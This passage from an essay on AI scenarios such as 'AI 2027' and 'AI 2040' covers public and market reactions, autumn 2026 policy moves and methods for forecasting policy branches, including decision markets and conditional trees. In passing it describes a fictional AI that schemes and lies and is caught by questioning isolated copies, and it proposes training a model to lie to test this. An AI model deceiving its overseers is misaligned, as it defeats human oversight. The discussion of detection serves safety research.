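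*AI 2027* was less successful at prompting alternative scenarios. The team had offered prizes for them, but Lifland was disappointed by the results, given how many people had read the original. A few strong alternatives would have let officials compare *AI 2027* with scenarios that branch at different points, but its two endings had little competition.

### What readers made of AI 2040

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, drew a different kind of argument. It clearly recommended a plan, so critics mostly attacked the plan. Axios' *First look* reduced it to "slow everything down", then mentioned a verified deal between the United States and China, openness about research, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

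Mowshowitz, who surveyed the reactions, expected five points to survive in public discussion: slowing down, making a deal with China, monitoring the world's computing power, threatening to destroy it if the deal fails, and expecting everything to move very fast anyway. The list leaves out research transparency, which he describes as a key focus of the plan and which Kokotajlo cares about a great deal.

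Some informed readers also left out important details when describing the plan. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok dismissed it as another call to pause and work out what to do. Larsen replied that it recommends scaling up quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts, and pausing only then. Tabarrok answered that its number one recommendation was still to "buy time". A reader who had heard only Tabarrok's version would think the plan calls for a pause years earlier than it does.

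The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee rejected the premise of the scenario, which he found so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. He saw a chasm between people who think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and people like him who don't, and thought each side struggled to believe the other was serious. His objection applies to the story before any government makes a choice, so it makes no difference to him which of the five plans is best. Lee would need a branch on the disputed fact, in which AI becomes very capable but still takes decades to transform the economy, rather than more branches on policy.

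Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he would side with the detractors if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the authors if he were sure that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he had no idea which was true. He suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Each side could accept this because each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to it, since people have crossed earlier red lines without hesitating.

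Other readers treated *AI 2040* as a conditional forecast, as its authors had hoped. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, had no firm view on how hard it is to control AI or how fast it will change the economy. He took the assumptions as given and was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions. This kind of reading is useful, but it requires telling assumptions from conclusions, which Ngo and many others found hard. Charlie Bullock, who liked the piece, joked that he wanted to begin his next draft bill with a 25,000-word adventure novella.

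Many doubted that the United States and China would ever sign such a deal. Some argued that China might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that kept it in second place, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. If both are true, no treaty could satisfy both governments. Mowshowitz conceded that finding acceptable terms would be difficult at best, but he pointed out that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible before they were signed, and that the lockdowns of 2020 would have seemed absurd a few months earlier.

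Smaller agreements look more likely. In October 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). This would be much less than joint control of the chip supply, but it would give the two governments some practice at sharing information about AI, which joint control would require.

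Kokotajlo also seems to have learned from the response. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. By the time of his interview with Lawfare, he had revised his estimate of Plan A's chances. Publishing a policy branch can inform the forecaster because the reactions are evidence about whether anyone would choose that policy.

### A scenario and the stock market

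Investors have also responded to an AI scenario. In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It is written as a report from June 2028, after AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed and loans have gone bad. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day, American share prices fell, including those of companies in the story, such as DoorDash and American Express. Financial reporters named the scenario as one of the causes.

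Investors were also reacting to new American tariffs announced over the weekend, and IBM's shares dropped sharply after Anthropic described how its AI could modernise the old computer code that many of IBM's customers depend on.

Share prices are still better evidence than an interview, because they record what investors did and when. An analyst could compare the companies in the story with similar ones that it left out. If, hypothetically, the first group fell 6% and the second 2%, tariffs and general gloom would explain two points of the fall, and the story might explain the other four. But Citrini presumably chose companies that were vulnerable to AI, so Anthropic's news could have hurt them more than the others.

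A fall in prices also doesn't show that traders believed the story. Suppose investors think that a crisis like Citrini's would cut share prices by 40%, and the scenario raises their estimate of its probability from 5% to 7.5%. Prices should then fall by 0.025 × 40% = 1%, even though investors still think the crisis is unlikely. A trader who thinks the scenario is nonsense may also sell if she expects others to panic, much like the depositors of Merton's bank. The Citrini case therefore makes it likely that a scenario can affect decisions worth billions of dollars, but we can't tell from it whether the scenario improved those decisions.

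### The policy moves of autumn 2026

Several policies of autumn 2026 resemble parts of the AI scenarios. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *AI 2040* also calls for outsiders to check the companies' work, though in far more depth.

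Kokotajlo testified to the Senate the day after the accord was signed, so his testimony can't have influenced it. When *AI 2040* came out in July, Axios was already writing that the administration had "just" come around to the idea of AI safety, so the new scenario didn't cause that change either. *AI 2027* came out early enough to have contributed. But Mowshowitz traces the government's new attitude to Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, and a real system probably alarmed officials more than a fictional one had.

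The proposed ban on superintelligence has a similar history. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September that the bill would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders had promised the bill in response to a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said that even the people who build AI concede it could endanger humanity. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, links the wider interest in Congress to recent cyberattacks and the fear that developers are losing control of their models.

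The bill also resembles Plan S, the shutdown that *AI 2040* rejects, more than the plan that *AI 2040* recommends. If the scenario did reach the bill's sponsors, it didn't persuade them to adopt its main proposal.

A general resemblance like this is weak evidence of influence. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a scenario influenced a bill. After the cyberattacks and resignations of 2026, a bill to restrict AI might have had a 70% chance of appearing with the scenario's influence and a 60% chance without it. Seeing the bill should raise her estimate only from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54%. A distinctive detail would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a treaty required both countries to destroy their new data centres if the deal collapsed. If such a clause had a 10% chance of appearing with the scenario's influence and a 1% chance without it, seeing it should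 raise her estimate from 50% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closer to such a detail. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments likewise set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it in steps. But that ceiling depends on inspections and joint control of chips. Several AI companies have also had policies since 2023 that require stronger safeguards for more capable models, so OpenAI could have arrived at its proposal by extending its own policy to its competitors.

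## Can policy branches be given probabilities and tested?

A government that takes up one of these proposals will want to know how much it would lower the risk. Forecasters can give the government a probability, but it can easily ask for the wrong one. The chance of harm in futures where a government pauses AI development is not the same as the chance of harm it would face by deciding to pause, because governments don't pause at random.

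### When a good policy looks dangerous

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a warning state, in which officials have seen alarming signs from an AI system. They then pause 90% of the time, and the chance of serious harm is 50% with a pause and 70% without one. Otherwise things are calm. Officials then pause only 5% of the time, and the chance of harm is 5% with a pause and 10% without. Out of 1,000 such futures:

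| State | Decision | Futures | Futures with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pause | 180 | 90 |
| Warning | No pause | 20 | 14 |
| Calm | Pause | 40 | 2 |
| Calm | No pause | 760 | 76 |

Harm occurs in 92 of the 220 futures with a pause, or 42%, and in 90 of the 780 without one, or 12%. Anyone who saw only these two figures would conclude that pausing more than triples the danger. Yet a pause lowers the risk in both states:

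Always pausing: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%

Never pausing: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 22%

The 42% is still a correct conditional forecast, and some people need it. An insurer abroad who hears that the government has paused should raise his estimate of harm from 18% (the overall figure) to 42%, because officials who pause are probably alarmed. The minister who makes the decision already knows which state she is in, so she learns nothing from the pause and should compare the two figures for that state, either 50% with 70% or 5% with 10%.

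Statisticians write the insurer's figure as P(harm | pause) and the effect of imposing a pause as P(harm | do(pause)). Converting one to the other requires knowing what the officials were responding to, which forecasters often don't know. Forecasters can weight branches by their probabilities using either quantity, so they can't tell from the calculation that they have used the wrong one for their question.

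In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, which builds an AI forecaster, describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage, depending on whether the United States passed a legislative pause on frontier training by the end of 2026. The model gave 62% with a pause and 8% without. It put the chance of such a law at 1.5%. Its explanation was that Congress would pass one that quickly only after a severe shock, which would account for both the law and the damage.

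To get causal answers, FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical in which everyone else reacts realistically. It thinks this works only when a specific person supplies the background and will soon make a decision that can't easily be reversed. The method suits a foundation considering a grant but hardly suits Congress considering a pause, and FutureSearch notes that it didn't fix its own opening example. It also says the method is based on practice rather than theory, so users have to take some of it on trust.

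### Recent forecasts of what AI policies would do

A simpler approach is to tell people to ignore how a policy came about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did this when it asked economists and other groups what six policies would do to the American economy. In the economists' median answers for 2030, a "Manhattan Project for AI" costing 0.4% of GDP a year would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Retraining support would add 0.1 points to growth and raise the share of adults in the labour force by half a point. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month would leave growth unchanged and lower that share by two points.

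The economists also estimated how likely the United States was to adopt each policy by the end of 2026, from under 1% for a basic income to 15% for the Manhattan Project. Some climate researchers refused to put odds on this kind of choice. The economists did so without difficulty, at least for the next few months, though their odds may have been wrong.

Many of the survey's respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely. An ordinary conditional question would therefore have mixed up the effects of a basic income with the effects of the AI that led to it. Karger and colleagues told respondents to ignore this link and also asked for each policy's effect in a scenario of rapid progress, which is like comparing pause and no pause within the warning state. Specifying the scenario removes the most obvious problem of this kind, though not all of them.

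The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* used a similar design with 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the figure rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

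The same study shows an advantage of forecasting a condition separately from its consequence. The experts thought the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Their error about the date doesn't discredit the 1.5% estimate, which assumes that AI has this capability, but it does make the 0.3% estimate look out of date.

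### Only one branch gets a score

Even a forecaster who asks the right question can't check all her answers. Suppose she tells a government that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it slows down and 40% if it races. The government races, and nothing terrible happens. Her forecast for racing scores 0.4² = 0.16 on the usual squared-error measure. Her forecast for slowing down gets no score, so saying 1% or 90% instead would not have changed her result. Nobody can therefore check the difference between the two risks, which is what the government wanted to know.

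Having many decisions helps only partly. A foundation that funds hundreds of projects can check whether those with a forecast of 40% succeeded about 40% of the time. But it can't see how the projects it turned down would have done with funding, and it turned them down partly because of the forecasts. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about one type of project may therefore never find out.

Forecasting platforms have the same difficulty with conditional pairs, in which people forecast an outcome both if some event happens and if it doesn't. The platform cancels the question whose condition fails, so at most half of each pair gets a score. According to FutureSearch, regular users of the platforms Metaculus and Manifold know that the gap between the two forecasts may not reflect the event's effect on the outcome, but a policymaker who comes across such a pair probably won't know this.

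### Betting on each option

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which use betting to advise on decisions. He dates the proposal to 25 April 1996 in *My Best Idea* (2026). His slides, *Conditional Markets*, give the example of moving American troops. Traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if the troops move and war follows, and another that pays $1 if the troops move. If these cost 6 cents and 30 cents (invented prices), the market's estimate of the chance of war after a move is 6 ÷ 30 = 20%. A second pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and the government compares the two. Hanson calls this *futarchy* when a government uses it to choose policies.

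Decision markets are meant to get people with relevant knowledge to reveal it by betting. But because the market cancels bets on the option not taken, they may do better by lying. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she corrects A's figure and leaves B's alone, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. Her bets on B are then cancelled, and she profits from having been right about A.

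Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to formalise this problem. They proved that if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honest prediction the best strategy for every trader. Banning traders with a conflict of interest wouldn't solve the problem, because the expert in the example has no stake in who gets the job.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the expert's score by the chosen option's chance. Suppose her correction to A's figure would normally earn her $10 on average if the manager hired A. If there is a 5% chance that he hires A, she gets 20 times as much when he does, so her average gain is 0.05 × $200 = $10. If she lies about B and raises A's chance to 95%, her average gain from A is still 0.95 × ($10 ÷ 0.95) = $10. She gains nothing by influencing the decision, and her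 false forecast for B loses her money on average.

They also proved that no scoring method guarantees honesty if any option has no chance of being chosen. An option with a 1% chance needs payments 100 times the normal size, and the manager's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The proof assumes that traders care only about their average winnings and have no outside interest in the decision.

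A foundation could accept this for small grants. A government deciding whether to pause AI would have to let a lottery overrule it on a matter of national survival, and rivals, courts and voters would all have reasons to stop it from carrying out a result it disliked. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a milder version, in which about 5% of the changes the system would otherwise adopt are rejected at random. In the example of the 1,000 futures, that would cancel 11 of the 220 pauses and lead to harm in about two more futures. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for better information if the harm is a recession, but it would be very hard to defend if the harm is millions of deaths. Betting also works badly for such outcomes, since traders may not expect to collect their winnings.

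### The dispute over cause

Markets also have the problem of the insurer and the minister. In 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional markets show what tends to accompany a decision rather than what it causes. In a market on the chance of nuclear war if President Trump declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. They would also consider that a president who declared one might be inclined to take other dangerous actions, and the price would reflect both risks.

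Letting the market make the decision doesn't automatically help. In Dynomight's thought experiment, traders buy contracts on two coins. The coin with the more expensive contract is flipped, its contract pays $1 for heads, and bets on the other coin are cancelled. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, others will discover this and sell, the market will choose A, and she will get her money back.

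Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Until then, traders had priced B well above A, as predicted. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that prices can be badly biased, but only if new information arrives after traders set the price and before somebody decides. To avoid that order, he advises organisers to let people with inside knowledge trade, and to announce the time of the decision just before it happens. If the time is uncertain, they can hold a market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

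Hanson seems right about when the bias arises. In the pause example, if traders knew whether officials had seen a warning, the market would show 50% and 70%, or 5% and 10%, and either pair would be a sound guide. The misleading 42% and 12% arise only because the officials know something the traders don't. But a real government would base a pause on secret intelligence and companies' confidential test results. Officials who traded on these would be leaking them, and could profit from decisions they were about to make. So Dynomight's warning still applies to most decisions about national security.

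A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias can survive even if the market decides and officials have no secrets. Its example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would make the country slightly worse off. If traders believe that the market approves such extravagance only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy. Contracts that pay out after approval are then worth more, so the market approves the bull. Conversely, a useful bailout might be rejected because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

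The essay also calculates that a little randomness wouldn't help much. If the market approves the bull in 90% of good economies, deciding 5% of cases by coin flip lowers that only to 88%, so approval is still a sign of a good economy. Paying out only in the cases decided by coin flip would separate cause from correlation. But a rich contractor could then bid up its own proposal at little risk, since the market would cancel nearly all its bets.

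This argument works only if traders share a belief about what approval means. If they thought that only desperate countries build bronze bulls, the market would reject the bull. The essay therefore shows how a market could go wrong, but not how often. Its evidence from practice is thin. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like a new feature if the company tested it, and the less promising features traded too high. The essay suggests that traders may have taken the test itself as a sign of promise, but calls the evidence circumstantial.

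Others have defended having organisers cancel most markets at random. A reader commenting on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for) objected that this works only if the decision-makers agree to take part. Someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued him can't make Apple decide by lottery. The United States has the same problem if it wants to know what would follow from a Chinese decision. Despite the criticism, Dynomight wants more conditional markets, and recommends treating them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

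### Joining stories to short-term questions

Forecasters can score events along a branch even if nobody can score the whole branch. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting tournaments. Planners write several scenarios and then look for near-term questions whose answers would show which one the world is moving towards. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University took a similar approach on a public forecasting platform, breaking broad questions about technology and security into measurable indicators.

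A good indicator has different likely values in different scenarios. For example, the value of chip exports between the United States and China next year might be an indicator for a scenario in which they race, and the number of official meetings on AI might be one for a scenario in which they make a deal. Such indicators let forecasters get a score within months and give planners early notice of which branch the world is on, but they don't show what a change of policy would do.

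*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding better indicators. The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. For most interviewees, these events formed a path of increasingly strong warning signs, such as one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change if it happened or didn't.

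The main measure was the *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. An event that would raise her risk estimate from 2% to 20%, but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, is worth less than one that would raise it to 4% and has a 30% chance. For comparison, the team took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms:

| Question | Share of the uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove |
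|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (interviews) | 6.34% |
| An AI system deprives many people of assets, votes or movement (interviews) | 3.55% |
| Success in aligning superintelligence (platforms, highest score) | 0.28% |
| Restrictions on computing power (platforms) | 0.13% |

Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is good evidence that a question's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is worth asking. But eight people produced the scores, spending no more than a minute on each question. The superforecasters in the study were also already sceptical about AI risk, and even the answer to the best question would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty.

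Restrictions on computing power could be effective despite their low score, because McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal. Restrictions might make the world safer and also be a sign that it had become more dangerous. If these effects roughly cancel out, news of the restrictions would hardly change anybody's forecast, however well they worked. A tree like this can help a government decide what to watch, but choosing a policy requires asking what the policy would cause.

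Researchers will first be able to test the method's forecasts in 2030, when the first questions resolve, by checking whether people change their minds as much as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten of the questions open to the public. In a related result, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. A government could decide now how it would respond to such a finding.

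### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have begun to test the shared part of *AI 2027* by comparing the story's first months with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
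| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% is an average across categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose this method because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. At the 65% pace, the story's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they published the grades in February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than 2027. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier in its November update.

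Authors may grade their own predictions generously, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. Forecasters from FutureSearch (2026) had studied the team's models before publication and expected slower progress. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction one of six statuses and lists the evidence for and against it. Both endings belong under the status "Not Yet Testable".

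This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, and a reason to take the authors' views on the pace of AI seriously. It is little evidence for or against either ending, because both endings branch from the same story. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that humans would stay in control after a vote to slow down. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $20 billion shouldn't change her estimate, because it would have been the same either way. The endings depend on what goals a very capable AI would have, whether anybody would catch it scheming, and how a committee and two governments would react. Nothing that happened in 2025 tested the authors' judgement on those questions.

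Future events won't settle this either, because if a committee like the one in the story ever votes, it will take one branch and we won't be able to score the other. A catastrophe after a vote to race wouldn't show that slowing down would have prevented it.

The companies' lead is an exception, because slowing down uses it up. If several American companies are within two months of each other, it is also much less clear whose computing power the President should give to whom. So the failed prediction is a reason to consider the slowdown ending even less likely than its authors did.

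Researchers can also test some steps in a branch without waiting for a vote. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of remaining research on *AI 2040*, estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Any plan that relies on limiting chips depends on this number, and Larsen writes that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now, which researchers can measure. A laboratory could also train a model to lie and then question isolated copies of it, which is how OpenBrain catches Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. If the copies told the same lie without any contact, that ending would lose one of the steps it depends on.
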